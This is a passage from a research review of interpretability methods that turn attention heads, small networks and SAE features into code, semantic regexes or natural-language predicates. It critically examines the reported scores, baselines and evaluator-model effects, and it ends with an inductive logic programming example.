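The smaller values add up to 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 2.5. The larger ones add up to 3.0 in the first column and 0.5 elsewhere, so the IoU is 2.5/3.5 ≈ 0.71. Because every row adds up to 1 in both maps, the score depends only on the share s of the attention that the program puts in the right place: IoU = s / (2 − s). An IoU of 0.7 means that about 82% of the attention is in the right place.

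The final library has 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models. It came from fewer than 4,000 candidates and cost about $150 in explainer-model fees, or nine cents per head. The hand-set curve detectors, by comparison, took years of work.

### How well the programs fit

GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B predict the next token using only the current and earlier tokens, while BERT fills in blanks using the whole text. Hayes and colleagues report the fit twice and give different figures.

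| Model | Heads | Head's own program (appendix) | Best program in library (appendix) | Best program in library (main text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | – | – | 0.79 |

All the figures are mean IoU. The main text and the appendix differ by 0.07 or 0.08 for the same quantity, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The abstract gives a median of at most 70%, which is hard to square with a mean of 0.79 for Llama-3B. The ranking of the models is also somewhat uncertain, because the appendix describes Llama-3B's scores as moderate compared with the stronger matches in GPT-2. On either set of figures, the programs put roughly three quarters or more of the attention in the right place. The programs fit BERT worst, and most of its heads score low.

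The best program for a head was usually one that the explainer had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, so only six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama were best matched by their own program. If programs fit their own heads no better than other heads, we would still expect about one such match per model by chance. Some programs may have scored only slightly below a near-copy, but in TinyLlama the average gap was 0.39.

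So the explainer was poor at working out what a head does from examples of its attention, but better at producing varied programs for a search to choose from. The procedure resembles Network Dissection, except that a language model wrote the list of candidates. The best of hundreds of scores will be somewhat too high if the same stories are used both to choose the program and to report its score.

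Many of the winning programs are simple. Hayes and colleagues had the explainer sort the programs into six categories, and those that send attention mainly to the first token were the best fit for a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads. These dominate the early layers, while programs that use grammar are more common in the middle layers. The best programs beat three baselines in every model: attention to random tokens, attention to one random column, and attention spread evenly. None of these baselines always picks the first token, so it is unclear how much the more elaborate code improves on the toy program above.

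This also complicates the finding that larger models fit better. Hayes and colleagues suggest that in a model with more heads, each head has a narrower job that is easier to describe. But a few recurring programs cover nearly all of Llama-3B, many of them first-token programs with small variations. Larger models may fit better just because they have more heads that attend to the first token most of the time.

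### Replacing heads with their programs

A program can match most of a head's attention map and still miss information that the model's output depends on, because that information may come through the small share of attention the program misplaces. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the models with the programs' maps in place of the ones that the replaced heads would have computed. Each head's trained weights still determine what information it takes from each token, so the program replaces only the calculation of how much attention each token gets.

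They replaced the heads in order of fit, best first, and measured perplexity on TinyStories. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 10, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by "as low as" 16% on average across GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. That means the model assigns the correct next token about 14% less probability on a typical prediction. The programs were also derived from TinyStories, so this doesn't test them on unfamiliar kinds of text.

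The tests on less familiar text used six multiple-choice benchmarks covering science and everyday reasoning: HellaSwag, PIQA, SciQ, ARC-Easy, Social IQA and COPA. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly lower accuracy. However, each score is based on only 200 questions. When accuracy is near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a small loss could easily go undetected.

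#### Wrong programs and deleted heads

These results mean little without knowing what a bad replacement would do. In one comparison, each head received a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads. With a quarter of the heads replaced, accuracy on most benchmarks was close to guessing:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Llama-3B |
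|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.268 | 0.287 | 0.277 |
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.563 | 0.480 | 0.483 |
| SciQ | 0.25 | 0.385 | 0.255 | 0.323 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.255 | 0.257 |
| Social IQA | 0.33 | 0.370 | 0.362 | 0.368 |
| COPA | 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.553 | 0.523 |

The models clearly do not work with arbitrary attention. But programs in different categories often produce similar maps, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that their check for separation between the categories failed in all three models. This overlap should make the wrong programs less harmful, so it probably does not explain the collapse. However, it prevents the comparison from showing that the categories are meaningful.

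Deleting heads, which the researchers did by setting a head's output to zero, is the more informative comparison. Deletion did far less damage than a wrong program. The matching programs still gave lower perplexity than deletion at every level of replacement in GPT-2 and Llama-3B. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the benchmarks, programs and deletion gave nearly the same accuracy until roughly half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted.

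This is probably because many of the best-fitted heads contribute little to the model's output. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its attention somewhere, often on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A one-line program reproduces this pattern almost perfectly, so these heads are among the first to be replaced, and deleting them does little harm. A wrong program makes the same head fetch information it would normally ignore, which could explain why using a wrong program is so much worse than deleting the head.

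Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can almost completely capture the function of up to 30–40% of heads. The benchmark results do not support this for GPT-2 or TinyLlama, because deleting heads preserves accuracy about as well as replacing them with programs over most or all of that range. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs preserve something useful, as is the programs' advantage over deletion once more important heads are replaced. A substantial fraction of heads remain poorly explained, with an IoU below 0.6.

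The same control would suit a program for a feature. A researcher could run the overwriting test of Bills and colleagues with the program's predictions, then compare the damage with the damage from setting the feature to zero. The texts would have to include many places where the feature fires, because on ordinary text a program that always returned zero would do almost no damage.

### Turning a whole small network into code

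Hayes and colleagues look for programs that imitate a component from the outside. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, instead derived Python from the internal states of small networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ),  yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here x is the input, h is the memory and y is the output. The method trains the smallest network it can find that solves a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Next it collects the values of h, which often form tight clusters, and translates the clusters into bits or whole numbers. The network can then be written as a lookup table from one discrete state to the next, and an automatic search finds a short formula that reproduces the table.

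For adding two binary numbers, the memory formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits: the current digit of the answer and the carry. With clearer variable names, the core of the resulting program is:

```python
carry = 0
for x, y in zip(s, t):
    digit = x ^ y ^ carry
    carry = x + y + carry > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, written with the lowest digit first as 110 and 100, the program outputs 0 and carries 1, outputs 0 and carries 1 again, then outputs 1. The result, 001, is 4. This is the same method that children learn for decimal addition. Michaud and colleagues also used Dafny, a tool for proving that programs are correct, to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing on a sample of inputs cannot establish.

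MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, which was given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed, but language models have improved greatly since January 2024, so those 13 failures don't show what current models can do. MIPS failed when the clusters were too noisy to read exactly, and when a network stored information in continuous quantities, as in the networks trained to find the most frequent number.

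A program could run correctly and still be hard to read. On the task of summing the last five numbers, the code extracted without the simplification step was full of unexplained constants such as 198 and 483. After simplification, the program stored the last five inputs and added them.

#### Transformers

Michaud and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to later work. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies them. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method translates a trained transformer into an equivalent program, which can be enormous, then removes every part that barely affects the output. For one model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced the program from 16,201,616 lines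 to three. The three-line program counts how often each character appears and picks the one with the highest count.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small models on short inputs and counted an extraction as successful if the program gave the same answers as the model on at least 90% of inputs. Extraction succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a model also handled longer inputs, and for nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). It failed for every task on which the models did not generalise to longer inputs. The researchers infer that those models rely on tangled shortcuts that cannot be written as a short program.

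A failed extraction could plausibly mean that the model has no short program, but it can also have a technical cause. The method worked on models for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep. It failed on the model for depth three because one of the model's normalisation steps did not fit the method's assumptions. It would be surprising if only that model had no short program.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer that is easier to translate into a program. Each attention head ends up copying a single value from one position, and each small arithmetic unit takes only a few inputs. Python code extracted from this transformer matched MIPS on most of the tasks they shared and also handled tasks with continuous quantities, such as a moving average. When they removed the arithmetic units, the network found the larger of two numbers by directing attention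 to it instead, so the extracted program was different for the same task. Neither this design nor the RASP method has produced a program for a full language model, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues think a simple program for a whole one is unlikely to exist.

Language models can also read weights directly, with mixed results. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level models. In all 15 runs, its answer included the attention head that tests had identified as copying earlier text. But it also named English as the training language every time, although one model had trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters. It apparently guessed English because English is common, rather than inferring the language from the weights.

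### Programs from inputs and outputs alone

In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford, Tey and Jiang ignored the inside of the language model and looked for short Python functions that reproduce its answers. As with the Arabic proxy, only the answers have to match, which they call behavioural faithfulness.

For development, they used 11 hidden programs whose code they knew, such as a rock-paper-scissors judge. This setup resembles FIND, a benchmark that hides known functions from an explainer. They trained a small code-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of cases its program got right. With the best training step chosen for each task, the model's average pass rate was 0.91. The best average without training was 0.64.

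That model was given its examples. Another model, which had to choose its own test inputs over at most five rounds, scored only 0.61 after training, up from 0.28 before. Because the two settings used different models, the gap doesn't cleanly measure how hard it is to choose good inputs. After training, the second model more often tried zero, negative numbers and empty lists, where programs that agree on ordinary inputs may differ. It still had trouble with exact thresholds. One program for turning marks into grades had the right structure but put the boundary for an A at 90 instead of 93.

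Tey and Jiang then tried two behaviours of Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, Gemini saw a house's price, its floor area and its distance from a school, and answered whether to buy it. The recovered function returns "yes" if

`cost < 150000 and sqft > 1000 and distance > 0.2`

and "no" otherwise. It agreed with 87% of Gemini's answers on new cases. How good that is depends on how often Gemini said no. If it rejected 80% of the houses, a function that always returned "no" would score 80%. The last condition is also odd, since it rejects any house very close to the school. Gemini may really have answered that way, or the condition may be an accident of a small sample.

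In the other case, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers. The recovered function always returns the second number, which matched Gemini's choice 72% of the time. Guessing would match about 50% of the time, so Gemini does favour the second number on these prompts, but the function leaves more than a quarter of the choices unexplained.

This approach may suit features better than whole models. A feature is also a function from text to a number, and a researcher with access to the model can measure its activation on any text. An explainer could write a program, look for texts on which the program and the feature give different values, and revise the program. It would need access to the inside of the network only to measure the feature.

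### Code for features

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a version of the Hayes experiment for single neurons or SAE features, in which a language model writes general-purpose code for each one and researchers then put that code into the network. Two projects come close in different ways.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules for features from a model's weights, without a language model to write them. They trained an SAE on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 small, so each of their features is something that a head passes on. They also split the head's input into features, and calculated two numbers from the weights:

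- the attention score, which is how strongly a feature q at the current token draws the head's attention to an earlier token with feature k
- the value score, which is how strongly feature k then raises the output feature

If both are positive, they write the rule "k … q → output feature". For example, one first-layer feature follows the rule "If … then", which means it fires on "then" when "If" appears earlier in the text. An explanation is a list of such rules joined by OR.

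About 100 rules described a majority of the features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the 100 text fragments that activated a feature most with 100 that did not activate it at all. Only the first layer's rules can run on plain text, because each input there corresponds to a token. In later layers the conditions refer to other SAE features, so checking them requires running the language model and its SAE.

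The weights also contain information that is hard to get from examples of firing. One feature fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but the word "twitter" earlier in the text draws attention away and suppresses it. An explanation based only on strong firings would be unlikely to mention Twitter. Friedman and colleagues confirmed the general effect by adding suppressing words to the start of texts, which lowered the activations. It is unclear how common such exceptions are, because their paper variously reports them in over a quarter, over a third, and a majority of features. They also found a few features that depend on counts, including one that tends to fire more strongly when "games" appears several times.

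Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, had a language model write code to match groups of SAE features rather than individual ones. They wanted a fast way to decide which of several language models should answer a query. They sorted the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into 128 groups of features that tend to be active in the same documents. They then gave Claude Opus 5 descriptions of each group's features, along with typical tokens, and it wrote regular expressions and a rule for turning the matches into a number, such as a count. It revised them after seeing how well they ranked documents by the group's activity.

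The system chose models about as well using only these 128 numbers as a system that used a neural network to process the query (76.43% average accuracy against 76.41%). Always using the best single model gave 73.50%. The regular expressions clearly capture useful information about the text, but this doesn't show that they describe the features, because a system that used only the frequencies of words and short character strings reached 75.70%.

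The ranking is also a loose test of how well a pattern matches the features. It compares whole documents, so a pattern can score well without matching any of the tokens on which the features fire. Longer documents tend to have more firings, and also more commas and capital letters. The groups average 128 features, and the largest has 439, so one regular expression has to stand for every feature in a group.

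## Is there a useful form between prose and code?

Semantic regexes and natural-language predicates fall between code, which follows fixed rules, and prose, which readers have to interpret. A semantic regex keeps the structure of a regular expression and puts English words inside it. A natural-language predicate is an ordinary sentence that a language model judges true or false for each input.

### The semantic regex language

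Boggust and colleagues designed their language by examining thousands of features on Neuronpedia. They added a component when it captured a recurring pattern, let them describe more features and was easy to read. They stopped once the language could describe every feature they had looked at. They presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

Three primitives match pieces of text:

- **Symbol:** `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color".
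- **Lexeme:** `[:lexeme color:]` matches any form of the word, such as "colors" or "coloring".
- **Field:** `[:field color:]` matches words related in meaning, such as "red" or "blue".

Four modifiers restrict or combine them:

- **Context:** `@{:context politics:}([:symbol Green:])` matches "Green" only in political text.
- **Sequence:** `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches one part directly after the other, as in "colored yellow".
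- **Alternation:** `[:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]` matches either word.
- **Optional marker:** `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The explainer model is instructed to look first at the words on which the feature fires. It writes a symbol if they are always the same, a lexeme if they are forms of one word, and a field if they share only a meaning. It adds a context if all the examples share a topic that the pattern does not already imply, and it uses as few components as it can.

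Translating a prose description into a semantic regex can remove detail. In one 17-word description, a feature fires on "54" in years, times and other numbers linked to events. The semantic regex, `[:symbol 54:]`, omits the link to events. That detail is unnecessary if the feature fires on every "54"; otherwise, the regex is too broad.

In the prose explanation, the second feature fires on a politician's last name when it follows the person's title. The corresponding pattern is `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`, which would match "Senator Smith". This pattern covers the title as well as the name, and the language has no way to mark which part of a match fires. In one worked example for the evaluator model, the pattern is "of" followed by a capitalised word, and a passage counts as correct even though only "of" is marked.

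The third fires on the length of prison sentences:

`@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])`

This matches "30 years" in "sentenced to 30 years in prison" but nothing in "spent four years living in California". A regular expression could easily find both durations, but it would need a long list of prison-related words to tell them apart.

### Scores against prose

Boggust and colleagues used the language in the explain-and-score pipeline, with GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator. They took 100 features per layer from each of three sets of SAEs, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B (with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer).

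They compared semantic regexes with two kinds of prose. The prompt based on Bills and colleagues shows the explainer five examples with a number for each token. The prompt based on Paulo and colleagues shows 20 examples with the strongest tokens marked. The semantic regex prompt shows ten marked examples and a short definition of the language. Describing every GPT-2 feature would cost about $65 with semantic regexes, $68 with the Bills prompt and $54 with the Paulo prompt, so price hardly affects the choice.

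They used six metrics. Detection and fuzzing work as in earlier studies, except that random passages receive the same pattern of marks as activating ones. The mark-counting shortcut that Chen found should therefore not inflate the fuzzing scores. The other four are:

- **Clarity:** The evaluator writes new texts from the description, and the researchers run them through the model under study. The score is 1 if every new text activates the feature more than every random text, and 0 if neither group tends to be higher.
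- **Responsiveness:** The evaluator rates how well each passage fits the description, and the score measures how well the ratings follow the strength of the activations.
- **Purity:** This uses the same kind of ratings, but measures how well they separate activating passages from random ones.
- **Faithfulness:** The researchers amplify the feature while the model writes, then check whether the text fits the description more often than when they set the feature to zero.

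They then tested for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is worse by less than a set margin, here 5%. Each table cell gives the mean for semantic regexes, then the mean for the Paulo prose. An asterisk marks where the test showed non-inferiority.

| Metric | GPT-2 Small | Gemma, 16,000 | Gemma, 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.68 / 0.70* | 0.57 / 0.59* | 0.47 / 0.45* |
| Detection | 0.81 / 0.86* | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
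| Fuzzing | 0.83 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Responsiveness | 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.79* |
| Purity | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.75 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.49 | 0.28 / 0.40 |

The test succeeded in five of the 18 cases: clarity on all three sets, detection on GPT-2 Small, and responsiveness on the larger Gemma set. The detection result must have been narrow, since the rounded means differ by the full margin. Boggust and colleagues conclude that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language, but their figures support this only for clarity. The semantic regexes also scored below the Bills prose on purity, where the prose reached 0.71, 0.69 and 0.69.

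The patterns were otherwise significantly better than the Bills prose on clarity for all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma set.

The mixed results may arise because the patterns are too narrow. A narrow description can score well on clarity, because the evaluator only has to write texts that activate the feature, but it loses points on metrics based on existing passages for the firings it misses. The evaluator may also misread a notation it has only just learned, and the scores cannot distinguish between these two causes. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the description's form, because the explainer was given different numbers of examples, and the fuzzing tests marked tokens above 30% of the feature's maximum for the patterns but above 60% for the Paulo prose.

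### Length, consistency and depth

Semantic regexes have a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for the Paulo prose and 55 for the Bills prose. Some of the 41 characters are notation, since `[:symbol 54:]` uses 13 to name a two-digit string. But the Bills median is 84 characters below the Paulo median and only 14 above the regex median, so prompting for brevity could achieve much of the same reduction in length.

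Semantic regexes describe the same feature more consistently than prose does. Boggust and colleagues took five features per layer of GPT-2 Small and had each method describe every feature five times, using different random samples of the text that activates it. The descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time for semantic regexes, 12.2% for prose from the Bills method and 0% for prose from the Paulo method. The 0% exaggerates the disagreement, because two long sentences can mean the same thing without matching word for word, and a high rate doesn't show that the descriptions are correct.

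Identical wording still helps with search. Two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both fire on "Advertisement". Their prose labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", while both semantic regexes were `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. A plain text search for the regex finds both features, but a search of the prose labels could miss one. Neuron to Graph allows similar searches, but only over tokens, whereas with semantic regexes one can also search for every feature with a color field.

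The structure also lets researchers count parts across a whole model. Boggust and colleagues wrote patterns for 1,000 features per layer and found that the average number of components rises with depth. Single-primitive patterns become rarer, while sequences and alternations become more common. Fields, the most abstract primitive, increasingly replace lexemes. Boggust and colleagues interpret this as evidence that features in later layers are more complex, which agrees with earlier research that used other methods.

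However, a long pattern can also mean that the explainer failed to find the rule. It might write an alternation of five words because the feature is complex or polysemantic, or because it missed what the words have in common. The vertical-rail neuron had a three-part formula for this last reason. The trend would be more convincing if patterns in later layers predicted firings as accurately as those in early layers.

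### What applies the pattern

Semantic regexes look like code, but no program runs them. In the evaluation, GPT-4o-mini receives the pattern, a definition of the language and a passage, and it judges the match as a whole. It even judges symbols, which an ordinary text search could check without error. Some worked examples in the prompts break the language's rules. One contains `[:topic German Language:]`, although "topic" is not a primitive, and another leaves out the colon that should close a context. A conventional parser would reject both, but a language model can guess what they mean because it reads the notation much as it reads abbreviated English.

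Some of the ambiguity of prose therefore remains in fields with broad names, which can be as vague as a sentence. The pattern specifies that the title comes directly before the name, but not whether "Ambassador" is a political title or whether an article about a pardon belongs to the context of prison sentences.

Programming-languages researchers have built closely related languages in which a program does part of the matching. *Data Extraction via Semantic Regular Expression Synthesis* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "semantic regexes" for a different notation, in which `{v: Year | v < 1900}` matches a year before 1900. A neural network checks whether the string is a year, and ordinary code then compares it with 1900.

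Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, worked out how to run such patterns efficiently. They add one operation to regular expressions:

r ∧ ⟨q⟩

A string matches if it fits the regular expression r and an outside source, such as a language model, a database or a file system, answers yes to the question q. To find passwords left in source code, for example, the program locates text between quotation marks and asks a language model only whether that text looks like a password or a key. The model can be wrong about the password, but the program still can't accept a string without quotation marks. Giving the whole line to a language model would remove this guarantee.

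A matcher of this kind could probably run most semantic regexes for features. Given "Senator Smith", it would check whether "Senator" is a political title and whether "Smith" is a last name. Contexts would be harder because the matcher would have to judge all the surrounding text. The amount of computation is another obstacle, since a field can match a phrase of any length. A passage of 32 tokens contains 528 unbroken stretches that might qualify, although rules about word boundaries would remove many of them.

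Boggust and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the language itself:

- **Terse patterns:** A feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift received `[:field musician:]`, which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it.
- **Several patterns for one feature:** `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` picks out much the same text as `[:symbol German:]`, so a search for identical patterns misses some duplicates.
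- **Letter case:** The definition leaves open whether `[:symbol fruit:]` matches "Fruit". The explainer sometimes adds the capitalised form as an alternative and sometimes does not.
- **Grammatical errors:** The explainer and the evaluator both misuse the notation at times, for instance by misreading a primitive.

A flag for ignoring capitalization, which ordinary regular expressions have, would fix the third problem. Larger models may make fewer grammatical errors. Polysemantic features remain difficult because their patterns can turn into long lists of unrelated parts. In a small user study, participants mostly read the notation correctly after a brief introduction.

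### Yes-or-no sentences

If a language model has to judge the match anyway, it can also judge a plain sentence. Ruiqi Zhong and several groups of colleagues developed this approach to describe how two collections of text differ. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) names describing neurons as one use. The two collections are then the inputs that trigger the neuron and inputs that don't, and the description might be "is military-related".

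In their system, a proposer (GPT-3) reads five texts from each collection at a time and suggests a total of 60 sentences. A verifier, a smaller question-answering model, then tests each sentence on 400 random pairs of texts by answering whether it is truer of one text than of the other. The system selects the sentences that best separate the collections. On 54 classification tasks with known answers, an untuned proposer came close to the human description on four tasks by itself and on 17 with the verifier. Training the proposer raised the 17 to 33, and a larger trained proposer reached 41. Much of the benefit thus comes from testing the sentences on more text than the proposer can read.

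The first version compared texts in pairs, so it allowed sentences such as "is longer". A comparison of this kind has no truth value for a single input, so it cannot predict whether a feature fires there. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, required each sentence to be true or false of one text. "Mentions about family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". They score a sentence h by

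V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

where T(h, x) is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of text x. If A holds the passages where a feature fires, B holds those where it does not, and every answer is 0 or 1, then V is the recall minus the share of silent passages that the sentence wrongly accepts. This equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so V carries the same information as a detection score.

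*Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds a statistical model from conditions written in words, such as "is in English". Each condition has the value 1 for a text that meets it and 0 for one that doesn't, and the model computes a weighted sum of these values. Suppose "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" a weight of 3. A French sports report then scores 3, an English one −2, and an English recipe −5. The paper lists explaining what activates a neuron as a possible use, and a weighted sum like this could describe a feature that one condition strengthens and another suppresses.

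Their results also show that differently worded descriptions can fit the data almost equally well. In a collection of encyclopedia articles, the method recovered "sports" where the reference description was "athlete". The two picked out almost the same articles, with an F1 of 0.98. To tell them apart, a researcher would need texts on which they differ, such as an article about a stadium.

The sentence is not executable by itself. It becomes executable when a researcher also fixes the model that answers, the prompt it receives and the rule for turning its answers into a prediction. With M for the model together with its prompt and settings, the denotation is

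⟦φ⟧ = the set of texts x for which M answers yes to φ

The same formula holds for semantic regexes as Boggust and colleagues ran them. A researcher with this setup can compute precision and recall without reading any passages. The method is slow, because testing one sentence for each of the 24,576 features in a layer of GPT-2 Small on 100 passages takes about 2.5 million judgements. Zhong, Wang and colleagues list the slowness of these judgements as a limitation.

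The evaluator's prompt can change which passages an explanation matches as easily as the explanation's wording can. In the detection test of Boggust and colleagues, one worked example describes a feature for "guys" in the phrase "you guys". Three of its five passages contain that phrase, yet the sample answers mark all five as non-matches. These answers appear to come from the fuzzing test, where they were correct because the wrong words had been marked. An evaluator that learned from this example would reject genuine matches, whether the explanation was prose or a pattern.

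### Replacing the evaluator model

Two evaluator models can interpret the same description differently, as the literal and liberal readers did with "p.m.". The description then picks out a different set of texts for each model and gets a different score.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues define a sentence's meaning by majority vote among human readers and treat the verifier as an approximation to that vote. On this view, a better model brings the denotation closer to what people mean, and they found that larger and specially trained verifiers were more accurate. They add that there is no canonical way to interpret a sentence, since people from different backgrounds disagree about, for example, whether a text is offensive. Code is also more reliable for some conditions, such as whether a message contains a hyperlink, which a simple rule checked better than their verifier did.

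Boggust and colleagues repeated their evaluation on 520 GPT-2 features, using GPT-4o instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the mean with GPT-4o-mini first, then with GPT-4o.

| Metric | Semantic regex | Bills prose | Paulo prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.86 |
| Fuzzing | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.89 → 0.85 |
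| Responsiveness | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.91 |
| Purity | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.73 → 0.84 | 0.81 → 0.86 |

They conclude that the choice of model does not affect the comparison. This is true of the Paulo prose, which stays ahead throughout. But the patterns led the Bills prose on four metrics with the smaller model and only on clarity with the larger one. Most of these leads were small, although the reversal on responsiveness is clear. GPT-4o replaced both the explainer and the evaluator, so the Bills prose may have improved because of better descriptions, better judgements, or both.

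Chen's data on Neuronpedia's stored tests come closer to comparing evaluators. On fuzzing tests of features from the same SAE, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. The two models scored different runs, so the gap may not be due to the models alone. But it is as large as the 0.05 by which the Paulo prose beat semantic regexes on fuzzing for GPT-2 Small. Someone comparing two papers that used different evaluators could easily confuse a difference between evaluators with a difference between forms of explanation.

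Work outside interpretability suggests that such differences can overturn conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from social science with many models and settings, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Labelling errors led to wrong statistical conclusions in 31–50% of cases, even with highly capable models, and small changes in configuration were enough to reverse a result.

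Keeping the evaluator fixed removes only some of the instability. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) used Gemini Flash as the evaluator throughout and varied other parts of the pipeline. In one test they reworded the descriptions and measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, where 1 would mean that rewording had no effect. The share was 0.82 and 0.93 on the two models for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. So two descriptions with the same intended meaning can score quite differently on a fuzzing test. Average scores moved much less than the scores of individual features, which makes comparisons of averages, such as those of Boggust and colleagues, more reliable than judgments about whether one particular label is right.

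Even a fixed evaluator may answer the same question differently each time. Boggust and colleagues ran theirs at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which make a model choose its words partly at random. Huang, Amini and colleagues instead set the temperature to 0 and stored every answer, so that a repeated question gets the same reply. Stored answers also let other researchers recompute a score after the original model becomes unavailable. But they cover only texts the model has already judged, while a regular expression also gives a fixed answer on any new text.

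## What have program synthesis and inductive logic programming learned about finding rules from examples?

Explaining a feature means inferring a rule from texts that activate it and texts that don't. Two older fields study this kind of inference. In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that meets a specification, which is often a set of inputs with the correct outputs. In inductive logic programming (ILP), it searches for logical rules that separate positive examples from negative ones. ILP more closely resembles labelling features, and its definitions let us say exactly why a search for a rule fails.

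### Learning a rule from ten phrases

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) describes the general setup. An inductive logic programming (ILP) system receives positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, meaning facts and definitions that the rules may use. It returns a set of rules, called a hypothesis. A hypothesis covers an example if the example follows logically from the hypothesis and the background knowledge together.

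In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) call a hypothesis complete if it covers every positive example and consistent if it covers no negative example. On the examples given, a complete hypothesis has a recall of 1, and a consistent hypothesis that covers at least one example has a precision of 1.

Suppose that an invented feature responds to these phrases as follows:

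| Fires | Silent |
|---|---|
| ran 5 miles | ran 5 laps |
| a 40 kg sack | a 40 page book |
| 3 metres deep | many miles away |
| lost 9 pounds | kg or pounds |
| walked 12 km home | pounds lost in round 9 |

The background knowledge uses four predicates:

- `has(P,W)`: phrase P contains the word W.
- `next(V,W)`: W comes directly after V.
- `number(W)`: W is a number in digits.
- `unit(W)`: W is a unit of length or weight.

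Someone has to supply the facts for each phrase. If "ran 5 miles" is `p1` and its words are `a`, `b` and `c`, the facts are:

```
has(p1,a).  has(p1,b).  has(p1,c).
next(a,b).  next(b,c).
number(b).  unit(c).
```

The system can now test rules. Capital letters in the table are variables, and a rule covers a phrase if some choice of words for them makes every condition true.

| Rule | Firing phrases covered | Silent phrases covered |
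|---|---|---|
| `fires(P) :- has(P,V), number(V).` | 5 | 3 |
| `fires(P) :- has(P,V), number(V), has(P,W), unit(W).` | 5 | 1 |
| `fires(P) :- has(P,V), number(V), next(V,W), unit(W).` | 5 | 0 |

The first rule accepts any phrase with a number. The second also requires a unit, but it still covers "pounds lost in round 9". The third requires the unit to come directly after the number, and it is complete and consistent.

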